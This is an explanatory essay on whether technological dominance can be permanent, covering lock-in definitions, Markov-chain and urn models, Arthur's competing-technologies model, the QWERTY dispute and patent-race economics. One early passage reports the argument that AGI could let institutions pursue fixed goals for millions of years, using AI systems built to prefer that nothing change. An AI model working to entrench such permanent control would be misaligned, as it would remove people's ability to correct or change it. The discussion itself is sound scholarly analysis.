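# Can technological dominance be permanent when innovation never stops?

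## What permanent dominance means and how models represent it

Technological dominance is a position in which one technology or actor, such as a state, company or other institution, holds a decisive share of power or use that no rival can currently take away. This definition sets no duration, and people disagree sharply about how long dominance can last. Some think a leader could keep its position for millions of years while rivals go on inventing, while others think invention eventually displaces every leader.

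Whether market dominance can last is an old dispute in business. In *Market Power Is Permanent, and Technological Competition Does Not Remove It*, published on the opinion site Project Syndicate in 2023, the economist Mordecai Kurz denied that the monopoly power conferred by new technologies is short-lived. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited the economist Joseph Schumpeter to argue against "monopoly fatalism" about companies such as Amazon and Google. The Adam Smith Institute's *There is no such thing as a permanent monopoly* argued that technology eventually moves beyond the dominant producer's control, as happened to Microsoft with Android. Kurz's title and the Adam Smith Institute's conflict less than they seem to, because an economy could have a monopoly in every year of its history even if each monopolist fell within a generation.

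Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) would make it feasible to build institutions that, with high probability, pursue almost any chosen goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson doubts similar claims by the philosopher William MacAskill. Hanson adds that even a power that ruled all of Earth's civilisation would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here".

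### Forever, perhaps forever, and very long

Dominance is "permanent" here if it never ends. The probability of that can be one, zero or anything in between, and people often confuse these three cases. If it is one, the leader is certain to stay dominant forever. If it is in between, say 50%, the leader has that chance of lasting forever and otherwise falls. If it is zero, the leader is certain to fall eventually but could still last a million years first.

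Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution lasting for a very long time is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one. They accept that an alien civilisation, the exhaustion of usable resources, or a physical event that disrupts the whole universe could end even the most stable institution. A proof that nothing lasts forever would therefore not refute their claim, which requires a leader's risk of losing its position to be extremely small rather than zero. For a 90% chance of lasting a million years, that risk has to stay at about one in a million per decade. For a trillion years, it has to stay at about one in a trillion per decade.

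### Lock-in

Much of this literature uses the term "lock-in", but writers define it differently. For Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, some feature of the world is locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. They use the probabilities that a hyper-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still counting things like the weather as random.

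Under this definition, a lock-in narrows the possible futures but doesn't require anyone to be in control. Human extinction is one example. Another is independent groups sending colonists in so many directions that global coordination becomes permanently impossible, which is close to the opposite of dominance.

The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier used a different test for lock-in, whether key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden told the newsletter Future Matters in 2023 that he and his co-authors dropped this test because much of their scenario relies on AI systems designed to have a stable preference for keeping things as they are. For such systems, it makes little sense to distinguish being unable to change something from not wanting to. He also conceded a limit of their own definition, which counts as lock-in both an unchanging tyranny and a democracy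 that has worked through every argument it can think of and is now unlikely to change its mind.

MacAskill (2025), in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, calls this before-and-after definition of lock-in the best he knows, but still finds the term awkward. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can escape, so it leaves out rulers who could change course but never do. Defining it as a state that persists leaves out other cases. If either the United States or China became the world's hegemon after the arrival of superintelligence, the regime might later change dramatically, yet the moment that settled which country won would still have shaped everything after it. The before-and-after definition covers that case but is imprecise, because nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence",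 meaning effects that could easily not have occurred, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is.

That suits his purpose of comparing the value of different futures. For the narrower question of whether a leader keeps its lead, the before-and-after definition works well enough given probabilities, which formal models supply.

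### Markov chains

The usual tool is the Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and the probabilities of moving from each state to every other, or staying put, at the next step. Its one strong assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the system got there. Grinstead and Snell's textbook chapter *Markov Chains* illustrates this with R. A. Howard's example of a frog jumping between lily pads. The probability that the frog lands on a given pad next depends only on which pad it is on now.

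An absorbing state is one that the system leaves with probability zero. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* uses the standard example of a drunkard who walks left or right with equal probability along a four-block street and stops for good when he reaches either end, his home or a bar. He ends up at home three times in four if he starts one block from it, but only one time in four if he starts one block from the bar, so the starting point has a permanent effect on the outcome.

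In an ergodic chain it does not, since the long-run behaviour is the same wherever the system began. (Textbooks usually add that every state must be reachable from every other, which excludes a chain with a single trap that everything falls into.)

Metastable states are an awkward case for defining permanence, because a system stays in one for a very long time but eventually leaves. *Metastability and small eigenvalues in Markov chains* describes a set of states divided into regions, where the system settles quickly within a region but takes far longer to cross into another. The paper calls a precise definition "a rather tricky business". Bovier, Eckhoff and colleagues, in *Metastability and low lying spectra in reversible Markov chains*, proved for a large class of chains that each metastable state's mean exit time can be computed precisely and that exit times very nearly follow an exponential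 distribution. Under an exponential distribution, the expected time remaining doesn't depend on the time already passed, so a reign that has lasted a thousand years is as likely to end in the next year as a new one.

### Two rivals

Take two rivals, North and South, and let each step be a decade. North leads at the start. In the two-way model the lead changes hands with a chance of 1% per decade, whoever holds it. The one-way model is a copy with a single number altered: North's chance of losing the lead is zero. (South, if it ever led, could still lose.)

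In the two-way model, the probability that the same leader stays ahead throughout five decades is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, while in the one-way model it is 100%. Fifty years of observation would therefore probably not distinguish the two models.

| Time from the start | Two-way model: North has never lost the lead | Two-way model: North holds the lead | One-way model: North holds the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
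| 50 years | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 1,000 years | 37% | 57% | 100% |
| 5,000 years | 0.7% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 million years | practically 0% | 50% | 100% |

In the two-way model, a reign lasts 1,000 years on average, so the lead changes hands about a thousand times in a million years. Both states are metastable and the chain is ergodic, so knowing that North led at the start barely helps predict who leads 5,000 years later. In the one-way model, North's lead is an absorbing state, meaning it never ends, even though this model agrees with the two-way model about the observable past.

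Watching for longer helps surprisingly little. Compared with a model in which North has a 1% risk of losing per decade, the one-way model is favoured by odds of 20 to 1 only after North has reigned unbroken for nearly 3,000 years. If the true risk were 0.01% per decade, North would still have a 97% probability of surviving those 3,000 years. A single loss by North, however, would refute the one-way model. This is a difficulty for any definition that looks only at the past. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, treats a feature as locked in if it stays constant, within reasonable error bounds, over a long interval, and offers the Great Wall of China as an example. That makes lock-in measurable, but a record of stability cannot by itself show that the risk is zero. A modeller who sets the risk at zero needs an argument for why the leader cannot lose, or else is assuming it.

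The two-way model can be extended to give a leader some chance of lasting forever. Each decade, whoever leads also has a 1% chance of sealing its position, after which its risk of losing the lead is zero. North's present reign then has a one-half chance of lasting forever. If we include cases where North loses the lead and wins it back, its chance of ending up as the permanent leader is two-thirds. Sealing is a lock-in event in the sense of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman because it removes real uncertainty about the long run. The one-way model has no such event because North was certain from the beginning to end up on top.

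Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a similar argument in words. If a society has some fixed probability each year of entering a stable state, we should expect it to end up in one given enough time. MacAskill compares this to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in a slot. He is responding to people who infer from past turmoil that turmoil will continue, and his analogy succeeds as a reply to that inference.

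However, it assumes that a society never leaves a stable state once it enters one. Suppose a society waits 1,000 years on average before it enters a stable state, and each such state lasts a million years on average. The society then spends 99.9% of its time in stable states, even though every one of them ends. The difference between these states and permanent ones may not matter to somebody who cares about the next million years, but it does matter to a claim that dominance lasts forever.

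### Opening the model

All these chains are closed. They contain two rivals, fixed odds and nothing else, while real competition is open in at least three ways.

The mildest threat to dominance is a random disturbance, such as a war, an accident or a blunder, which shifts the players' positions but leaves the rules alone. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a tug-of-war in which two players fight battle after battle until one is a set number of wins ahead and takes a prize. When the required margin is very large, a growing lead discourages the laggard so much that the front-runner's chance of winning each further battle approaches 100%, even with many battles still to go. If there is a chance after every battle that the score resets to zero, the discouragement no longer builds up without limit and the lead stays reversible, a property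 the paper calls "transient dominance". The paper is about how much effort rivals spend on the prize, and somebody does eventually win it, so the result applies to the contest before victory and not to what happens afterwards.

A dominant player can lose its lead to a new entrant. In the one-way model, North's zero risk covers only losing to South, not to a competitor that does not exist yet. If such a newcomer, East, has even a 0.1% chance per decade of taking the lead, North's expected reign falls from forever to 10,000 years. Economists explicitly include entry in models of this kind. In *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (2026), potential entrants decide in sequence whether to enter, and a firm's technology never regresses, so an incumbent can lose ground without getting any worse.

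A disturbance pushes a system out of its current state, whereas a change in payoffs alters the odds of moving between states. A state that was absorbing, meaning that the system could never leave it, may no longer be absorbing under the new odds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give historical examples: agriculture brought people together in larger groups and so favoured hierarchy over egalitarian values, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

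None of this necessarily counts against the leader, since disturbances hit challengers too and an incumbent may repel every entrant. Modellers can also build a model that rules out permanent dominance. *On a Coupled Adoption-Opinion Framework for Competing Innovations* (2026) describes two technologies whose spread depends on people's opinions of them, while those opinions respond to use. The model has only one equilibrium with both technologies in use, and monopoly cannot emerge in the long run, though convergence to that equilibrium has not been formally proved. Coexistence follows from how the model couples opinion to adoption, just as North's permanent dominance follows from a zero in its model.

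### What is it that lasts?

A modeller also has to decide what counts as the same state. "North leads" could mean that the same government rules, the same technology is in use, or whoever rules pursues the same goals. One of these can persist while another disappears.

Hanson points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. He adds that software doesn't die either, but it rots. MacAskill is more interested in values that outlive the people and institutions that held them, and thinks the persistence of values matters much more than that of any individual or regime. He suggests that the American founders may already have achieved something like this, because the liberal values in their constitution have survived for over 250 years in a modified but recognisable form. Formation Research decides case by case how much modification its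 error bounds allow, so two people can look at the same history and disagree about whether anything lasted.

Technologies can outlast both. The QWERTY keyboard is still the standard long after the typewriters it came with fell out of use, although Formation Research, like many others, considers it a poor layout for typing English. People keep choosing it because other people have, so no ruler has to enforce it and no company needs to defend it. The economist Brian Arthur put this mechanism into a formal model of competing technologies.

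## How competing technologies become locked in

Arthur's best-known paper on lock-in came out in 1989, after four top journals had rejected the original version over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*. That original version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur 1983), considers two new technologies, A and B, that compete to replace an obsolete one. Both have increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more attractive to the next user as more people use it. For example, engineers improve a design as they gain experience with it, and a standard is worth more when more people share it.

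Adopters arrive one at a time, each when their old equipment wears out. They come in two equally common types, R and S. R adopters naturally prefer A, and S adopters naturally prefer B. Each adopter compares what A and B are worth at that moment, takes the better one and keeps it for good. Suppose the payoffs, in points, are these:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R adopter | 20, plus 2 per existing user of A | 11, plus 2 per existing user of B |
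| S adopter | 15, plus 2 per existing user of A | 20, plus 2 per existing user of B |

At the start, S adopters prefer B by 5 points. Each user by which A leads is worth 2 points, so an S adopter goes over to A once A leads by more than 2.5 users, which in practice means 3. R adopters prefer A by 9 points and go over to B once B leads by 5. Between these two limits everybody follows their natural preference. Each R arrival adds one to A's lead and each S arrival subtracts one, so the lead moves up and down like the running score in a coin-tossing game. Here is one possible sequence:

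| Arrival | Type | A is worth | B is worth | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | 15 | 20 | B | −1 |
| 2 | R | 20 | 13 | A | 0 |
| 3 | R | 22 | 13 | A | 1 |
| 4 | S | 19 | 22 | B | 0 |
| 5 | R | 24 | 15 | A | 1 |
| 6 | R | 26 | 15 | A | 2 |
| 7 | R | 28 | 15 | A | 3 |
| 8 | S | 25 | 24 | A | 4 |
| 9 | S | 27 | 24 | A | 5 |

The eighth adopter is the first to choose against their natural preference. From then on, every adopter of either type chooses A, and each adoption adds to A's advantage. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the lead as the state of a Markov chain, with the two limits as absorbing barriers. The lead reaches one of them with probability one. With these payoffs, reaching one takes 15 arrivals on average, and A wins five times out of eight because its natural supporters are harder to convert. Even if 60% of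 adopters were of type R, B would win about one time in ten.

The order in which adopters arrive can determine which technology they choose. Suppose there are ten adopters, five of type R and five of type S. If three R adopters come first, all ten adopt A. If the five S adopters come first, all ten adopt B. If the types alternate, the market splits evenly. Arthur calls whatever determines the order "historical small events", by which he means events that an observer of the market doesn't know about, whether or not they are truly random.

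Without increasing returns, small events average out. If extra users don't change how attractive a technology is, R adopters always choose A, S adopters always choose B, and the shares approach 50% each. If extra users make a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric power gets more expensive because the best dam sites are taken, adopters switch to whichever technology is behind. The barriers then push the walk back instead of trapping it, and the market again splits evenly.

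Nothing in the lock-in process favours the better technology. Suppose that all adopters are alike, that A starts at 10 points and gains 1 per user, and that B starts at 5 but gains 3 per user. The first adopter chooses A, which gives each later adopter more reason to choose it too. If everyone had chosen B, each adopter from the fourth onwards would have been better off. A small subsidy for B can't fix this later, because the gap it has to close grows with every adoption of A.

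### Urns

The Pólya urn is a simpler model of the same kind of feedback. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. If each ball is a customer and each colour is a technology, a technology with 70% of the market has a 70% chance of winning the next customer. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008), in *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, simulated this urn and found that any final split is possible, though the early draws soon make it predictable. Before the first draw, all final splits are equally likely, so the chance that one colour ends up with more than 90% of the balls is only 20%. Early luck has a permanent effect on market share, but usually no technology takes the whole market.

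In generalised urns, the feedback can be stronger or weaker than in the Pólya urn. A technology with k users has a pull, f(k), and its chance of getting the next user is its pull divided by the combined pull of all the technologies. In the Pólya urn, f(k) = k. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) gives the exact condition for a monopoly. If the sum 1/f(1) + 1/f(2) + 1/f(3) + … is finite for at least one technology, then with probability one a single technology takes every adoption after some point. If the sum is infinite for all of them, this has probability zero.

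If the pull is k², the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so there will be a monopoly. If the pull is k, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so there won't be one.

Oliveira (2018) sketches a short proof in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*. In an imaginary race, each technology gains users independently and, when it has k users, waits 1/f(k) on average for the next one. The average time it needs to gain infinitely many users is then the sum above. If that sum is finite, each technology would reach infinity in a finite time, and one of them gets there first. At that moment its rival has only a finite number of users. The order in which users arrive has the same probabilities in the race as in the urn, so in the urn the rival stays at that number forever.

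For identical technologies, the results that Gottfried and Grosskinsky collect give a range of outcomes:

| Pull of a technology with k users | Long-run shares | Does the lead keep changing hands? |
|---|---|---|
| √k | Equal | Yes, forever |
| k^0.75 | Equal | No, it eventually stops |
| k | Random | No |
| k × log(k + 1) | One share approaches 100%, though the others keep gaining users | No |
| k² | One technology takes all later adoptions | No |

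In the second row, one technology eventually takes the lead permanently but does not dominate, because its lead shrinks towards zero as a share of the market.

The last row reaches permanence differently from Arthur's model. Suppose the leader has 1,000 users, the rival has 10, and the pull is k². The chance that the next user picks the rival is about 0.01%, and the chance that the rival ever gains another user is about 10%. These chances shrink as the leader grows but never reach zero, so a monopoly is certain to arrive, but an observer can never be certain that it has. In Arthur's model, the chance that the next user picks the rival falls to exactly zero at the barrier.

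A clear leader can also take a long time to emerge. Oliveira shows that with a pull of k², the chance that the race is still close falls only tenfold when the market grows tenfold. Once a technology leads, though, it tends to keep its lead. If it has 52% of an already large market, its share will almost certainly never fall to 51%.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Arthur's barriers are absorbing because of four assumptions. No third technology ever arrives, the basic payoffs of A and B never change, each extra user adds as much value as the one before, and nobody who has chosen one technology later switches to the other. (Adopters also never choose by mistake, which matters more than one might expect over long periods.)

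Arthur himself points out that two technologies can share the market once the gains from learning are exhausted for both. In the example above, if the benefit of extra users stopped at 4 points, it could never overcome the S adopters' 5-point preference for B, so both technologies would survive. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel replaced the two types of adopter with a bell curve of preferences and switched off the increasing returns at different moments. They concluded that there is no lock-in unless further returns keep stabilising it.

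Even unlimited returns to adoption don't always lock in a single technology. Cantner and Vannuccini (2016), in *Innovation and Lock-in*, cite a result by Andrea Bassanini and Giovanni Dosi that technologies may go on sharing a market if adopters' preferences vary enough. The intuition is that however far ahead the leader gets, there may always be someone whose preference for the other technology is strong enough to outweigh the leader's advantage.

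The payoffs can also change. Arthur thought the most common real case was a technology that suited the conditions of its time and survived after they changed, such as the narrow gauge of Britain's railways or the programming language FORTRAN. Suppose that in the example A has reached 1,000 users while B is stuck at 2. B would have to improve by about 2,000 points to win the next S adopter, and by 2 more points for each arrival after that. Any one-off improvement would be too small if it came late enough. But if the benefit of extra users stops growing at 100 points, an improvement of 92 points is enough, whenever it comes. A lock-in can therefore withstand every possible improvement only if the benefit of extra users grows without limit, or if something else limits how much better a rival can get.

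Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, report simulations in which lock-in usually persisted even when they changed the strength of the network effects by orders of magnitude. When still larger changes forced a break-out, the market typically locked in to the other technology. They argue that a break-out needs a third force besides the market and the technology, such as political decisions.

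The formal argument uses two coupled processes. Each decays at a rate *a*, and a coupling of strength *D* amplifies any difference between them. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the difference grows at the rate 2*D* − *a*. If *D* is below *a*/2, small differences die out, and if it is above, they grow until the old balance breaks down. A lock-in can end this way, but the equations give no estimate of how often real markets cross that threshold.

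*A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (Scialla, Patriarca and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who can change their minds, whereas Arthur's adopters choose only once. Each of 1,000 simulated people uses an incumbent technology, a challenger or both. Users of the incumbent add the challenger if they encounter it often enough within 730 steps, or two years if a step is a day. People who use both eventually drop one if they don't use it enough. The challenger always starts with 5% of the population, so a typical incumbent user encounters it about 584 times in two years.

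When adoption took only 260 encounters, the challenger quickly replaced the incumbent if people favoured it once they had it, but most people kept both if they had little preference between the two.

The other two cases bear more directly on permanence. In one, adoption took 650 encounters, slightly more than most people had. The incumbent kept nearly all of the use for over two years, but a few people adopted the challenger and exposed others to it, and the challenger then suddenly took over. In the other case, adoption took 620 encounters, but people who tried the challenger seldom taught it to others and found it hard to keep using. There the incumbent stayed dominant until the simulation ended after about 19 years. The two cases would have been hard to tell apart from usage in the first two years alone.

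In these simulations, people can switch from the incumbent to the challenger but can't switch back. Switching back takes 50,000 encounters within two years, and a person has only about 11,700 encounters of any kind in that time. Scialla and colleagues chose the 50,000 threshold to study movement in one direction, so any victory by the challenger is permanent by assumption.

### When the menu changes

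In all these models, the competing technologies are available from the start. According to Cantner and Vannuccini, the economist Ulrich Witt objected in 1997 that competition rarely begins in such a "virgin market". New technologies keep arriving, and they usually face an established one. In Witt's model, an entrant displaces the incumbent if it can gather a critical mass of users. Andreozzi (2002) adds in *Network Externalities, Critical Masses and Converters. An Evolutionary Analysis* that the critical mass depends on compatibility with the existing standard as well as on efficiency, so a more efficient technology doesn't necessarily need fewer users to displace the incumbent.

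In *The arrival of the new*, Marengo and Zeppini study urn models in which balls of entirely new colours, representing new options, are sometimes added. In some versions of the model, the success of past innovations changes how often this happens. In the simulations in the paper's 2016 journal version, periods of innovation give way to periods of selection among a stable set of options.

However, a new technology doesn't displace the dominant one just by becoming available. If technology C arrives when A already has 1,000 users, it faces the same 2,000-point handicap as B. In *Unlocking a lock-in*, Windrum (1999) asks what else has to happen for one technology to replace another, and expects long periods of stasis separated by sudden bursts of change.

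Windrum and Birchenhall (2004) simulate this in *Structural change in the presence of network externalities*. They distinguish succession from substitution, in which a new product does the same job better, as the CD did when it replaced the vinyl record. In a succession, the new technology also does something the old one couldn't, which attracts new kinds of user. For example, cars first competed with horse-drawn trams in cities, but later created the suburban commuter and the travelling business rep.

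In the simulation, established firms first have time to improve their designs and build up a network of users. Then new firms arrive with a new technology, along with new groups of consumers. Four things affect whether the newcomers take over:

- how far the direct benefits of the new technology outweigh the old one's network
- whether the old firms respond by improving their own products (the "sailing ship effect")
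- the difference in price, which tends to favour established firms because they produce at scale
- how long each side has had to develop its designs

New consumers matter because they may not care much about the network that protects the incumbent. They offer a more convincing way out of lock-in than a change in one of Arthur's parameters, since a new technology can gain users without first winning over the incumbent's most loyal ones. But Windrum and Birchenhall impose the shock on their model themselves, and only once. Whichever technology prevails afterwards faces no further entrants, so the simulation can show how a dominant technology falls but not whether every dominant technology will.

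### The QWERTY dispute

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, made the typewriter keyboard the standard example of lock-in. He argued that QWERTY succeeded because typists' skills have to match the keyboards in offices, a common layout makes training cheaper, and people who have learned one layout are reluctant to learn another. Arthur gives a similar account, in which Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 to stop the type bars of early machines from jamming, Remington made about 1,000 of the machines, and employers, typists and teachers then reinforced one another's choices. Arthur also cites a report that the Dvorak keyboard, invented in 1932, is 35% faster.

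Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. The best-known result in Dvorak's favour came from a 1944 US Navy study, and August Dvorak himself was apparently involved in it. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page about the layout, concedes that the Navy's experiments were biased at best. In the 1950s, a properly controlled study by Earle Strong for the US General Services Administration found little advantage in Dvorak. Journalists kept repeating the original story anyway, and Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) collects examples from several newspapers and magazines.

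Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of having an agenda and of leaving out facts that cast doubt on Strong's study, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, defends QWERTY more strongly than Liebowitz and Margolis do. He argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time. Cantner and Vannuccini report his view that QWERTY would win again if history were rerun, which would mean its success owed little to chance.

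The critics have the stronger argument about speed. No trustworthy experiment shows a large advantage for Dvorak, so QWERTY is weak evidence that markets get stuck with much worse technologies. That doesn't refute David's mechanism, because typists would have the same reasons to stay with QWERTY if the two layouts were equally good. In a later reply to his critics, David separated whether history affected an outcome from how much was lost as a result, which is hard to measure because it requires comparisons with alternatives that never happened.

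Whether a lock-in can be permanent depends on how large an advantage it can resist. QWERTY has lasted for about 150 years, but against a rival that may be only slightly better or no better at all. QWERTY's survival is therefore weak evidence that it would withstand a text-entry method that was several times faster and took an afternoon to learn.

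## When an innovation race leaves the leader safe

Unlike QWERTY, which survives without anyone defending it, a company that leads because its technology is better has to defend its position, since rivals can invest in something better still. Economists model this as a race in which each firm decides how much to spend on research, knowing that its rivals face the same decision. Whether the leader stays ahead then depends on which firm has the stronger reason to keep spending.

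### Who would pay more for the next invention

In 1982, the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that an incumbent monopolist usually has a stronger reason than an entrant to obtain a new patent. Suppose a monopolist earns 10 a year, and a new patent would let an entrant into its market. If the entrant got the patent, competition would leave each firm with 3 a year. The patent is therefore worth 3 a year to the entrant, but losing it would cost the monopolist 7 a year. In an auction the monopolist would outbid the entrant, even if it did not intend to use the invention. The argument works whenever two competing firms earn less in total than one monopolist, which is normally true because competition lowers prices.

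The argument is weaker when several incumbents share the market. Each gains from keeping the entrant out but would rather another incumbent paid for it. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) shows that a joint venture can solve this problem, and that the incumbents have an incentive to form one unless the patent offers a major cost reduction.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the result depends on an unstated assumption that nobody can sell a patent after winning it. If firms can trade patents, whoever is best at research wins the race, and one firm then buys the other's patent. The market is still a monopoly, but either firm could be the monopolist. Gilbert and Newbery's argument therefore better supports the claim that a monopoly will last than the claim that the same firm will keep it.

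Jennifer Reinganum reached the opposite conclusion in 1983 by making the date of the invention uncertain. In her 1984 follow-up, *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half the time. Suppose a monopolist earns 10 a year from its current product, and an invention would make that product worthless and earn its owner 14 a year. A successful challenger gains 14 a year, while a successful monopolist gains only 4, because its new profits replace its old ones.

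The two arguments differ in what happens if the monopolist does nothing. In the auction, somebody gets the patent today, so the monopolist can't keep its present position by waiting. In Reinganum's race, the monopolist goes on earning 10 a year until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. Gilbert and Newbery replied that the order in which the firms move explains the disagreement, not uncertainty. Vickers concluded that no assumption about the order of moves is entirely satisfactory if each firm sets its spending once and for all.

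Models of a race for a single patent are little help in judging whether dominance can be permanent, because they end when one firm wins. Giovannetti (2001), in *Perpetual Leapfrogging in Bertrand Duopoly*, summarises two models that extend the race to a finite series of inventions. Reinganum found that leadership passes from one firm to another when each invention is drastic enough to make the previous one obsolete. Vickers found that the same firm keeps the lead when improvements are smaller and firms compete on price.

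### Why laggards give up

A leader is also safer if its rivals stop trying. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that it can take little to make them stop. In its simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery depends on how long it has been researching. Research loses money at first and pays off later, and the prize is large enough to support one firm but not two.

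Suppose North starts a month before South, and a firm with 30 months' experience would continue whatever its rival did. North reaches 30 months first. South, with 29 months' experience, would lose money by continuing against a rival that is certain to stay, so it would quit. Both firms can foresee this from the start, so South has no reason to spend anything in the earlier months either. It drops out at once, although its chance of making the discovery would have been almost as good as North's.

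This reasoning fails if South can jump ahead. In a second version of the model, a firm has to make a preliminary discovery before it can work on the patentable one. South might make the preliminary discovery first by luck and become the favourite. Depending on the model's parameters, South quits immediately, continues for a while, or stays in the race unless North makes the preliminary discovery early enough. South can also catch up if North learns about South's research only after a delay, but as that delay shrinks towards zero, the tiny head start becomes decisive again.

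Vickers and Christopher Harris asked how far ahead a firm has to be before its rival gives up. In their model, a firm can be further from the finish and still make its rival give up if it values the prize more, is more patient or is better at research. Usually one firm is strong enough to run the race as though its rival didn't exist. An incumbent gains a further advantage if it only wants to stop its rival from winning.

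These models of Harris and Vickers contain no uncertainty. When Vickers made progress uncertain in a tug-of-war between two firms, both firms cut their effort sharply once one took the lead, but neither stopped completely until one had won. In that case, discouragement makes the leader's risk of being displaced small but not zero.

*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models two firms that innovate forever, where what matters is how many more innovations one has made than the other. Firms invest in two situations. A firm that is far enough ahead invests to outstrip its rival and make its lead durable, while a firm that is behind invests to regain the lead and to avoid falling so far back that its rival's lead becomes secure. Competition is therefore not generally fiercest when the firms are closest, unlike in Vickers's races. The model's rules don't guarantee either firm durable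 leadership, which a firm has to secure through research spending.

Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, had volunteers play races with no fixed end. In theory, small changes in the set-up determine whether competition continues or one player becomes entrenched as leader. The volunteers' strategies were far less sensitive to such changes than the theory predicts, and in most versions of the experiment the races tended towards entrenched leadership.

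### Leapfrogging forever

In Giovannetti's model, two firms can keep overtaking each other indefinitely under certain conditions. They sell identical products and compete on price, so the firm with the lower cost takes the whole market and sets its price at its rival's production cost. Either firm can pay a fixed fee to adopt a better technology, and each adoption makes a further improvement available.

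The follower has more to gain from adopting. If it adopts, it becomes the new leader and sets its price at the old leader's cost, which is lower than the previous price, so customers buy more. If the leader adopts instead, the price doesn't change.

Whether the leapfrogging ends depends mainly on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Suppose each new technology halves the cost of production, and the first leapfrog earns the new leader 10 per period. If a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1%, every later leapfrog also earns 10. If it raises sales by about 2%, successive leapfrogs earn 10, 20, 40 and so on. If it raises sales by only 0.5%, they earn 10, 7.1, 5, 3.5 and so on, until the next technology isn't worth the fee.

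Perpetual leapfrogging therefore requires an elasticity of demand (the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price) of at least one. The fee must also be low enough for the size of the market, and firms must discount the future enough that their growing profits have a finite present value. If the elasticity is below one, adoption in the model stops and the last adopter leads forever, but only because innovation has ended. Giovannetti considers only regular patterns of adoption and acknowledges that irregular ones may exist.

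Leapfrogging doesn't depend on such a steady supply of improvements. Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2015), in *The Dynamics of Bertrand Price Competition with Cost-Reducing Investments*, make technological progress uncertain and find that leapfrogging is the typical outcome when two firms compete on price. In Vickers's model, by contrast, one firm wins every time. An important difference is that Vickers's firms bid for patents, so a leader can keep each invention from its rival by paying more. Giovannetti's leader can't do this, because anyone who pays the fee can adopt the technology.

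### Two steps ahead

In *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth*, Liu, Mian and Sufi (2019) argue that low interest rates protect leaders. They begin with a simple example in which two firms climb a technological ladder one step at a time. The firms can be level, one step apart or two steps apart, and a two-step lead is permanent by assumption. When the firms are level, each earns a profit of ½ per unit of time. Otherwise the leader earns 1 and the follower 0.

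Let the unit of time be a decade. A firm can choose to advance at an average rate of η steps per decade if it spends η²/2 per decade on research. Its best choice of η turns out to equal the value it would gain by moving up one step. Solving the equations for two interest rates gives the value of being in each position, which includes all future profits and research costs:

| Position | Value at 10% interest a year | Value at 1% interest a year |
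|---|---|---|
| Two steps ahead, permanently | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| One step ahead | 0.85 | 6.25 |
| Level | 0.43 | 2.46 |
| One step behind | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Two steps behind, permanently | 0 | 0 |

In an industry where one firm is a single step ahead and the interest rate is 10%, the leader would gain only 0.15 from another step, while the follower would gain 0.37 from drawing level. The follower therefore invests more, and the leader has a 28% chance of getting two steps ahead before the follower catches it. At 1% interest, the leader would gain 3.75 and the follower 1.96, so the leader invests more and its chance rises to 66%. Including cases where the firms draw level but the original leader still wins, its chance of becoming the permanent leader is 64% at 10% interest and 83% at 1%.

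Low interest rates make a permanent lead far more valuable, but they also make level firms compete much harder. At 1% interest, each level firm spends about 7 per decade on research while earning ½. This discourages the follower, which would have to go through that competition before it could take the lead, and encourages the leader, which can escape it by taking one more step.

The interest rate has no effect on whether a permanent leader emerges, because one firm is certain to get two steps ahead eventually, and in this example a two-step lead is permanent by assumption.

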